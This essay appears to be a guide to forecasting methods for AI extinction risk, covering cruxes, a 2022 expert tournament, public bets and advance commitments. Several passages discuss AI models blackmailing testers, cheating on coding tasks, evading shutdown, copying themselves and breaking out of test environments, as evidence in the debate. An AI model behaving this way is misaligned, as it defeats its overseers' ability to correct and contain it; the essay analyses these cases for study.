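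The Bayesian truth serum is better suited to a large anonymous survey about the respondents themselves. Researchers have used it to ask psychologists about dubious research practices, and slightly more admitted to these when told that the method rewarded the truth. An organiser could ask staff at AI companies and safety charities whether they publicly state a higher or lower risk than they believe. The organiser should be careful about promising that honest answers score best, since this is true only if the method's assumptions hold. Lehmann considers the promise potentially deceptive, and respondents who discover that it was misleading may not trust the next survey.

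Self-resolving markets are still worth using only as an experiment. A sensible trial would run one alongside an ordinary market on questions that resolve within a few months, with traders who have different sources of information. If the two markets produced similar forecasts even when traders knew the rules and had money at stake, the case for trying a self-resolving market on a question that nobody can check would be stronger.

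The safest way to ask about the probability of extinction itself is to have people report both what they believe and what they expect the others to say, and to pay them only for the accuracy of the second answer. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock planned something similar, called "shadowing", which would pair each long-range question with a prediction of the other team's median so that forecasters got some feedback within days. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked people for their own probabilities and for predictions of other participants' forecasts. Under this approach, a forecaster who believes the probability is 20% but expects the others to say 1% can report both numbers and still earn the prize. Only conscience and reputation give forecasters a reason to report their own beliefs honestly, but the prize no longer gives them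 a reason to misreport them.

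## Choosing near-term questions that separate the two sides

Ordinary scoring works for questions about next year, but it is hard to find ones whose answers are also evidence about extinction risk. A near-term question is a *crux* if its answer would change at least one side's estimate of that risk by a stated amount.

### How to find a crux

Each side starts with two numbers: the probability c that some event will happen, and the risk a that they would see if it did. The risk b that they would see if it didn't happen then follows, because

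current estimate = c × a + (1 − c) × b

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the example of Alice, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, she would raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, she can't consistently stay at 20%, and her estimate has to fall to (20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65, or 15.7%.

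They rank cruxes by *value of information*, which is how much the answer should improve a person's logarithmic score. Someone who honestly reports a probability p expects a penalty of

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At 20%, Alice's expected penalty is 0.500. Once she knows the answer, it will be 0.593 if she has moved to 28% and 0.434 if she has moved to 15.7%. Weighted by the 35% and 65% probabilities she gives those two outcomes, these average 0.490. The question would therefore remove about 2% of her uncertainty, about as much as most of the best questions anyone has found.

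Someone who doubts the risk can't consistently think she is likely to become much more worried later, because that expectation should already have raised her estimate. If Dora puts the risk at 0.1%, she can think there is at most a 10% chance that some future answer will raise her estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Similarly, she can think there is at most a 0.5% chance that it will rise to 20%.

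Two people can disagree about whether an event will happen, or about what it would mean. In both rows of this invented table, Carl's overall risk estimate is 18% and Dora's is 0.4%.

| | Carl: chance of event | Carl: risk if yes; if no | Dora: chance of event | Dora: risk if yes; if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree about whether | 60% | 30%; 0.1% | 1% | 30%; 0.1% |
| They disagree about meaning | 50% | 26%; 10% | 50% | 0.4%; 0.4% |

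In the top row, the answer ends the dispute because both forecasters will then say 30% or both will say 0.1%. In the bottom row, Carl will learn something, but the gap between them will still average 17.6 points, the same as today. An organiser who asked only Carl would learn that the answers in both rows matter to him, but not that only the top row's answer would narrow the gap.

The organiser also has to say what "if it happens" means. Suppose the question is whether the US will pass a strict AI law. Carl may think the law itself would reduce the risk, but that Congress would pass it only after something frightening had happened. His estimate of the risk could go down if he considers only the law's effect, but up if he also considers what its passage would imply about earlier events. Rosenberg and colleagues think most of their participants included those implications. This is the right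 reading for a crux, but it means that a forecaster who gives a higher estimate if the law passes isn't saying the law would increase the risk.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the largest attempt so far to compare people's near-term and long-run forecasts. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast AI, nuclear, biological and other risks. They worked in teams, wrote their reasons, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody could check in time.

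| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The AI rows give the AI experts' forecasts, and the last row gives those of experts in all the fields. The superforecasters were more doubtful than the experts but less doubtful than Grilo. Their 0.38%, spread evenly over 78 years, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly 500 times his annual figure for all causes together.

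Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They also found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Their explanation is that people look for evidence to confirm their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by the right answer. But someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only in 2040 would produce the same pattern. The explanation also applies equally to doubters, whose forecasts for 2100 can't be checked soon either.

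The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* points out that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in strange ideas.

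The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the institute asked for percentages and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds. That is a 750,000-fold difference, larger than the gap between Hubinger and Grilo. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had measured it. Anyone testing a crux should ask a few people for both percentages and odds before trusting the answers.

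### The first 38 answers

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
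| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The median superforecaster expected AI to win the olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI systems won it in July 2025.

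Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row gives likelihood ratios between 2.2 and 3.7. The four results are far from independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all four scores. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, therefore overstates the evidence. If the four results amount to a single piece of evidence, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

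The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The climate experts were different people from the AI experts, but both groups expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

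Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but the typical individual did no better than two crude formulas, one that projected no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Such questions barely separate someone who says 1% from someone who says 3%.

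The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long run. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of each long-run risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither side can therefore claim that better forecasters share its view of AI risk.

Accuracy and views on risk could still be related. Even with all 169 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and 38 questions measure skill only roughly. If luck accounted for most of the differences in people's scores, a modest real correlation could easily go undetected.

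More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have said that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (0.99 / 0.91), so one "yes" would outweigh a couple of dozen independent "no" answers to similar questions.

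### Twenty-two people look for cruxes

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 doubters, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants. The doubters spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31. Moderators ran about 35 video calls between opponents, who had to summarise each other's views before proposing cruxes.

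The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The doubters' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even this small convergence was due in large part to the news. GPT-4 had just come out and politicians were starting to talk about AI. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three gave the public and political response as their reason. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover, which doesn't really mean they were less worried. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

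The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. They turned 33 into questions that each person answered in about ten minutes, and four into questions that took about an hour. The table shows group medians for six of them. Each median can come from a different person, so the rows don't fit the formula exactly.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes; if no | Doubters: chance | Doubters: risk if yes; if no |
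|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25%; 22.8% | 1% | 1%; 0.10% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6%; 32.4% | 3% | 0.10%; 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 28%; 16.7% | 5% | 1%; 0.02% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 2%; 23.8% | 5% | 0.10%; 0.10% |
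| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40%; 18.9% | 2% | 0.20%; 0.12% |
| US growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 25% | 25%; 25% | 10% | 0.10%; 0.10% |

The question on alignment, or making AI pursue the aims its makers intend, is an example of the two groups disagreeing about what an event would mean for the risk. Both groups gave a solution a 5% chance. A solution would remove most of the concerned group's fear but wouldn't affect the doubters' view, since they had never thought an unsolved theoretical problem was much of a threat.

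The question in the top row was one of the best cruxes for bringing the two sides together. The doubters had little patience with theoretical arguments but said that a demonstration would raise their estimate tenfold. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years passed without one. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The possible change looks much larger as a ratio. If evaluators found these abilities, the ratio of the concerned group's median to the doubters' would fall from 250 to 25.

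For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This makes sense because a superforecaster who hears that other superforecasters have become worried can infer that something important has happened. But the question doesn't tell an organiser what to look for. The next step would be to ask the superforecasters what could change their minds. Christiano was one of the five named safety researchers, and his warnings in late 2026 don't suggest he is moving towards halving his estimate.

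The two groups disagreed largely about timing. The median doubter gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the doubters gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and widespread misery. But the doubters' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Some doubters also disliked being called sceptics, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

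No single question explained more than about a tenth of the disagreement. The organisers didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, and such a combination might have changed their views much more. The study was also small. Open Philanthropy, which has long funded AI safety work, paid for it and recommended many of the concerned participants. Other researchers working with different participants might find questions that explain more of the disagreement.

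### The olympiad forecasts

Near-term questions can separate people who have argued for years. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky were debating how suddenly AI would become powerful, and looked for something they could check. They staked credibility rather than money on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six hard problems for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records his forecast as 8% and Yudkowsky's as more than 16%.

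Google and OpenAI announced in July 2025 that their systems had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the question resolved "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky two thirds of the weight. If no AI had won, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, raising his share to only 52%. Christiano had worked this out beforehand, but thought it would also be reasonable not to update much, since neither of them had considered the question very carefully. Both had thought a gold medal unlikely, and a commenter who gave it a 30% chance made a better forecast than either of them.

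The result was partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated five of the 2025 problems at 25 or less, which had happened in only one other year since 2000. He rated the sixth at 50, which he calls "brutal", and neither system solved it. Models could already solve problems about as hard as the other five, so Epoch AI concludes that the medal mainly showed greater reliability. Christiano had foreseen that an AI might win gold on an easy set, so he gave 8% to a gold medal and only 4% to solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano gets no credit over him for that forecast.

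Before the result, Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He expected to move somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He didn't say that a gold medal would change his estimate of extinction. He and Yudkowsky both took the danger seriously, and the question separated them over how fast AI would improve. They had also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could take a comparable risk, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

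### Is the case for doom testable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, complain of a similar failure in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They were responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces AI systems with alien goals, and that these systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory predicts about weaker systems, without demanding a murderous superintelligence as evidence. They say that if it makes no such predictions, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

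Yudkowsky and Soares list some evidence, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that these vices are rare and recognisably human. Millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting. Its friendliness could be an act, but we would need a particular reason to assume so, just as we would to assume that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

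The main reply is that AI becomes dangerous only past a threshold. Until then it is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, but afterwards safety methods have to work on the first try. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay adds that deception may not appear until a system is capable enough to benefit from it, and that a lack of experiments doesn't make a logical argument invalid.

If the threshold theory is right, good behaviour today is only weak evidence of safety, but it must be some evidence if bad behaviour counts as support for the theory. Suppose a reader gives the theory a 20% chance of being true. She thinks a year without serious misbehaviour has a 90% chance if the theory is true and a 95% chance if it is false. A quiet year lowers her estimate to 19%, and a bad year raises it to 33%. So if Yudkowsky and Soares count the blackmail in their favour, they must count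 good behaviour slightly against them. Likewise, if Barnett and colleagues count years of friendly chatbots as evidence against doom, they have to count a model that resists shutdown as evidence for it, even if resisting shutdown is a very human thing to do.

Concerned forecasters also reply that the doubters' theory is no better tested than their own. If both theories predict that weak AI will mostly behave well, its good behaviour isn't evidence for either, and nobody has yet tested the claim that superintelligent AI will be safe. This is a fair answer to a doubter who is sure of safety, but it doesn't support a forecast of 95% doom, because two untested theories should leave a reader's estimate near where it started.

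Barnett and colleagues make a claim that people could test fairly soon. They expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which it can resist control in some situations but not others, and they expect developers to find and fix problems during that stage, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. An organiser could choose a fault, such as cheating on coding tasks, and ask whether a fix that works on one model will still work on a much more capable one. If fixes repeatedly stop working as models improve, that should count against Barnett and colleagues' view. If fixes keep working, Yudkowsky and Soares could say that AI has not yet reached the threshold. They would then need to say what an AI past it could do, so that others could recognise one. If people built such an AI and remained in control of it for years, that would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory.

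### Being right about speed

Several people who once dismissed talk of powerful AI now think they were wrong. The journalist Dylan Matthews left a 2015 effective altruism conference worried that a good movement was wasting itself on a technology that didn't exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he calls that view obviously wrong. He had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now has much more trust in the people who expected rapid progress, partly because some of them have also forecast individual years well. Their main mistake for 2025 was underestimating how much AI companies would earn.

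In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) argues that cautious people should change sides too. Sceptics used to say that forecasts of powerful AI relied on hunches instead of trends. There are now trends, and they point towards rapid progress. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every three months. AI companies' revenue was also growing extremely quickly. Schubert thinks anyone who expects a long wait for powerful AI must now explain why these trends will stop.

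Commenters objected that METR's tasks are tidier than real jobs, that useful but limited AI can also make a lot of money, and that a trend is no basis for prediction unless someone can explain what drives it. These objections are reasonable, but doubters' forecasts have been too low for several years in a row. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasts of AI test scores that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both guessed too low at first. By the second year the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters were still guessing too low. People who expected fast progress have sometimes underestimated it too, as Yudkowsky did when he bet against a computer winning at Go.

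People who took AI seriously early have clearly been more accurate about the speed of AI progress. How much this should affect a forecast of extinction depends on why someone doubted it. In the adversarial collaboration, the doubters already gave a 90% chance to very powerful AI by 2100. If all their 0.12% risk came from such AI, learning that it was certain to arrive would raise their estimate only to 0.12% / 0.9, or about 0.13%. An AI winning a maths medal has little bearing on their main reasons for doubting extinction, which were that killing everyone is hard, that many things would have to go wrong together, and that people would respond to early signs of danger.

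Doubters should worry more if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives early than if it arrives late, because an early arrival leaves more years before 2100 for something to go wrong. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.2%, and at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. A doubter who had relied on AGI arriving around 2450 should therefore have raised their estimate by now, perhaps several-fold. But 1% is only a twentieth of the concerned group's 20%.

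Matthews says his mistake was dismissing the possibility that AI would matter enormously, and that the people who got this right still disagree about how dangerous AI is. He works for Open Philanthropy (since renamed), so his praise for people it funds is somewhat weaker evidence, though this matters less for his admission that his 2015 article was wrong.

### One incident, two readings

The breakouts from test environments that Anthropic and OpenAI had admitted by September 2026 bear much more directly on the dispute about danger than test scores do, but the two sides can still interpret such events in opposite ways.

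Carl would say that AI systems are now doing what the theory warned of, and that companies can't contain even today's models. Dora might say that software pursuing a goal it was given got past weak security. She might add that people noticed, the companies disclosed it, and everyone survived and can fix the security.

Suppose Carl thinks such a breakout had a 60% chance of happening by now if AI is on course to cause extinction and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so his estimate of extinction risk rises from 20% to 43%. Dora thinks careless testing made a breakout likely in either case. She puts the chances at 50% and 45%, a ratio of 1.1, so her estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.11%. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, but the incident has pushed them further apart. Even if Dora accepted Carl's ratio, her estimate would rise only to 0.3%.

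The best crux from 2023 sets a stricter standard than either of their readings. It requires METR or a similar group to conclude that AI can plan how to replicate itself, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Leaving a test environment could be a step towards any of these, but it doesn't establish all three, and a company's admission doesn't count as an evaluator's finding. The incident alone doesn't require the doubters to make the tenfold increase they had predicted, but it should make them reconsider the 1% chance they gave to such a finding by 2030.

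People can give inconsistent answers about what a frightening event would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about "escalating warning shots", in which AI kills people in two separate events, the second larger than the first. Concerned participants who had ten minutes to answer gave a median risk estimate of 37% if this happened. In a version that took about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate if it didn't happen. The wording may have differed and the group was small, but both answers are sensible. A deadly accident would show that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting in time.

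More specific questions would work better than "Will an AI escape?" An organiser could ask whether, in the next such incident, the AI will copy itself to a machine its developers don't control, hide what it has done, or continue after someone tells it to stop. All three are unlikely on Dora's account of the badly locked door and considerably more likely on Carl's. The organiser could also ask whether the same kind of breakout will happen again within a year of the company announcing a fix. Before the next incident, both sides would have to write down their forecasts and what they would conclude from each answer.

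## Committing in advance to what would change one's mind

People rarely write down in advance what would change their minds, but many have said it aloud. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls what he and his sceptical colleagues would have said twenty years ago about an AI takeover. They thought there would be plenty of warning. AI agents would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and AI would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even one of the seven Millennium Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. That would be the time to panic. By September 2026, agents had broken out of containment, and people and AI together had solved one of those problems, Navier–Stokes.

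Aaronson describes his present view as the sceptical position of 2006, updated for the news. He complains about people who respond to each AI achievement by saying that nobody ever doubted it, then name a new one that would make them reconsider. The complaint is fair, but his memory is the only record of what the sceptics said would change their minds. A sceptical colleague could reply that the breakout he had in mind was one that did lasting damage. Nobody had said how likely the warning signs were, or how much more likely a takeover would seem after them.

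### What to write down

A usable commitment states a claim, a probability, a date, resolution criteria, a named judge, and how much the author will update on each result. It is posted publicly, somewhere the author can't edit it. Suppose two forecasters make such commitments. Dora currently puts the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, and Carl puts it at 20%.

| | Dora | Carl |
|---|---|---|
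| Claim | An AI system will escape and resist removal | Fixes for bad behaviour will keep working as models improve |
| Probability | 5% | 30% |
| Date | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2028 |
| What counts as "yes" | Without anyone telling it to, an AI copies itself to a computer outside its developer's control, and is still running there 72 hours after the developer starts trying to stop it | An outside evaluator lists three faults that developers say they fixed in 2027. In the same companies' best models of late 2028, each fault appears in under 1% of test runs |
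| If the facts are unclear | The judge decides by 31 March 2029 which answer is more likely | If nobody runs the tests, the result is void and Carl names a new question within a month |
| Judge | Mei Tan, a retired computer-crime investigator; Omar Reyes in reserve | The same |
| New estimate if "yes" | 0.5% | 12% |
| New estimate if "no" | 0.08% | 23.4% |
| Where it is kept | A dated web page, with copies at a public archive and with both judges | The same |

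Carl and Dora have each picked an event that would move them towards the other's view. Carl could easily have listed only disasters that would make him more worried. Dora specified 72 hours because she could otherwise dismiss any escape as brief and harmless.

### The averaging check

Once Dora has stated her present estimate, the 5%, and where she would go after a "yes", she has no choice about where she goes after a "no". As with Alice's estimates about AI evading shutdown, the weighted average has to equal her present figure:

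0.05 × 0.5% + 0.95 × b = 0.1%

so b = (0.1% − 0.025%) / 0.95, or about 0.08%. Suppose she had promised to rise to 0.5% after a "yes" but to stay at 0.1% after a "no". The average would be 0.12%, so she should already be at 0.12%. This is an easy mistake to make, because a "no" feels as if nothing has happened. Carl's numbers pass the same check, since 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 23.4% is 20%.

Numbers can average correctly and still not be what a person believes. Dora can test hers by working backwards. If extinction is coming, her figures imply that the chance of the escape by the end of 2028 is

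0.05 × 0.5% / 0.1% = 25%

and if it isn't coming, the chance is just under 5%. She should ask herself whether she believes both. If she thinks that an AI capable of killing everyone would almost certainly have escaped somewhere by then, 25% is too low and she has promised too small an update.

Other news will arrive before 2029, so promising a likelihood ratio is safer than promising a final number. Dora's ratio for a "yes" is 25% divided by 5%, or about 5. If something else has raised her estimate to 0.3% by then, a "yes" should take her to about 1.5%. If she had promised only to move to 0.5%, she could keep that promise with a much smaller rise than her ratio requires. Her ratio for a "no" is 75% divided by 95%, or about 0.79, and Carl's ratios are about 0.55 and 1.22.

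### Gary Marcus marks his own work

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of generative AI, has put more forecasts in writing than most. In *Review of past predictions*, he gave 25 forecasts for 2025, 17 of them with high confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of those 17 as correct. He has also admitted misses, writing that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", whom he had not expected to keep funding OpenAI.

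Sixteen out of seventeen is a good record, but it is hard to say how good, partly because he gave levels of confidence without probabilities. If "high" meant 95%, he should have expected about one miss, and if it meant 80%, he should have expected three or four and was too cautious. Many of the 17 also predicted that things would stay as they were. Some of these could clearly have failed, such as the forecast that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, but others could hardly fail, such as the forecast that hallucinations (false statements that AI makes up) would continue to "haunt" generative AI. A quick way to spot the second kind is to write out the opposite of a forecast and try to imagine the evidence for it. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a page on a prediction market site, includes a similar forecast, that pure language models will still make stupid errors.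 Traders gave this a 50% chance, which may reflect doubt about the models or about what counts as stupid.

He forecast that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, that home robots would mostly be demonstrations in 2026, and that a public backlash would make AI an issue in that year's US midterm elections. He also said that 2025 would come to be seen as the peak of the AI bubble, but that valuations might rise before they fell, so almost no change in share prices during 2026 could prove him wrong. He expected these forecasts to be less accurate than his previous list because researchers had become more open to new methods.

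Marcus thinks his forecast about general intelligence still stands. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but not general intelligence, since Alpöge had guided the work for months. He also pointed out that the proof relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing for it, neither of which has an equivalent in biology or business.

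Aaronson might call that moving the test. Marcus can answer that he predicted in 2024 that methods that depend on checking would help mathematics more than other fields. In October, after an earlier batch of results from OpenAI, he also wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that the system could be a real step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean "with no generality whatsoever", and that OpenAI had published too little for anyone to tell which. This is nearly a commitment, and he could complete it by naming a discovery in a field without a proof checker, setting a date, and saying how far his forecast of general intelligence would move if AI made the discovery by then and if it didn't.

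Marcus doubts that AI is advancing as fast as companies claim, but that doesn't mean he doubts it could cause extinction. He has said that he would worry about rapid progress if alignment research didn't keep up. His record is evidence about how fast AI is advancing, and even a perfect record would be weak evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, which include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't,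 Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

Brundage should expect to gain from the bet only if he thinks the chance of eight tasks is above 20,000 / 22,000, or 91%. Marcus should expect to gain if he thinks it is anything lower, so his signing is weak evidence of what he believes, and the terms include a note against inferring his beliefs from the odds. The stakes are also lower than they look, because both men promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, and the loser gives up only the choice of charity. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

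The bet has just over a year left. Marcus wrote at the start of 2026 that no system had managed more than four of the ten tasks, and perhaps none. Three of the tasks are extremely hard: producing a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and a "paradigm-shifting", Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, each with little or no human involvement. An AI that did the other seven would still have to do one of these for Marcus to lose. A commenter thought that all three went well beyond general intelligence and that Marcus had got a good deal.

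The mathematical results of 2026 show how much the judges may have to decide. According to Marcus, the Riemann proof wouldn't count as the scientific discovery because a person steered it. If an AI proved something equally important on its own, the judges would have to decide whether mathematics is a science for this purpose. They would also have to consider how much was spent, because the terms seem to limit each task to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, and Aaronson reports that OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing for Navier–Stokes. Another task is to translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus and Brundage later clarified that this means 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas, so one enormous checked proof isn't enough. They could put these questions to the judges now, while neither knows which answers will help him.

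### A pandemic nobody could classify

The astronomer Martin Rees had predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within six months, starting no later than the end of 2020. In 2017, the psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against it, with the winnings going to charity. COVID-19 then killed far more than a million people. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), which the two wrote together, Rees explains that the bet excluded natural pandemics, so he would win if the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan and Pinker would win if it had jumped from animals.

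When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin. Pinker could have claimed the money, but both men immediately agreed to wait for better evidence. By June they thought the bet might never be settled. They had used Long Bets, and *Long Term Bets* notes that its users pay partly for someone to review the terms and resolve disagreements. The review hadn't prevented the problem, and there was no disagreement to resolve because both agreed that they didn't know who had won.

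Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, calls his bet with Rees a "too-vague-to-settle bet". The two men made it possible to settle by borrowing a criterion and a deadline from Metaculus. Rees would win if at least two of 11 public health agencies had said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. In the Spectator that December, the science writer Matt Ridley wrote that most of the agencies had taken no position, that Public Health England no longer existed, and that he didn't expect the Chinese agency ever to blame a Chinese laboratory. Pinker told Ridley that he would probably win the bet, but that he now put the chance of a leak at 0.6.

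So Pinker expected to win a bet about a claim he thought was probably true. The new criterion was clear, but it mostly measured whether officials were willing to commit themselves. Suppose two agencies would have spoken up in 5% of cases where there had been a leak and 1% of cases where there hadn't. Their silence would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.99, which would lower Pinker's probability of a leak only from 60% to 59%.

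Rees and Pinker, who each stood to lose $400, could have divided the money instead. If outside judges had put the chance of a leak at 60% on the final date, $480 of the $800 could have gone to Rees's charity and $320 to Pinker's. The judges might have been wrong, but the payment would at least have depended on the question the two men cared about.

A survivable AI catastrophe could be just as hard to classify. If a power grid failed after an AI agent and a tired engineer had both changed its settings, Dora and Carl would each blame the cause that fit their own view. They should write down a few borderline cases like this one beforehand and agree how each would count.

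### Who should judge

Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky have bet on whether AI will transform the world economy, with Caplan as the judge. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world production is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky expects to break even if he thinks his chance of winning is one in six.

The terms partly offset the unfairness of letting Caplan judge his own bet. Karnofsky needs only to reach the point where Caplan finds it "plausible" that production crossed one of the lines, so Caplan should rule against himself in a close case. Caplan also promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as factories that AI systems build in space for their own purposes. The loser has to concede publicly within three months. If either man dies first, no money will be owed, but one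 of three people Caplan has named will still declare a winner. Karnofsky is mainly trusting Caplan's honesty. Caplan would risk his reputation for settling bets if he judged unfairly, and a stranger with no such reputation would be a poor choice of judge.

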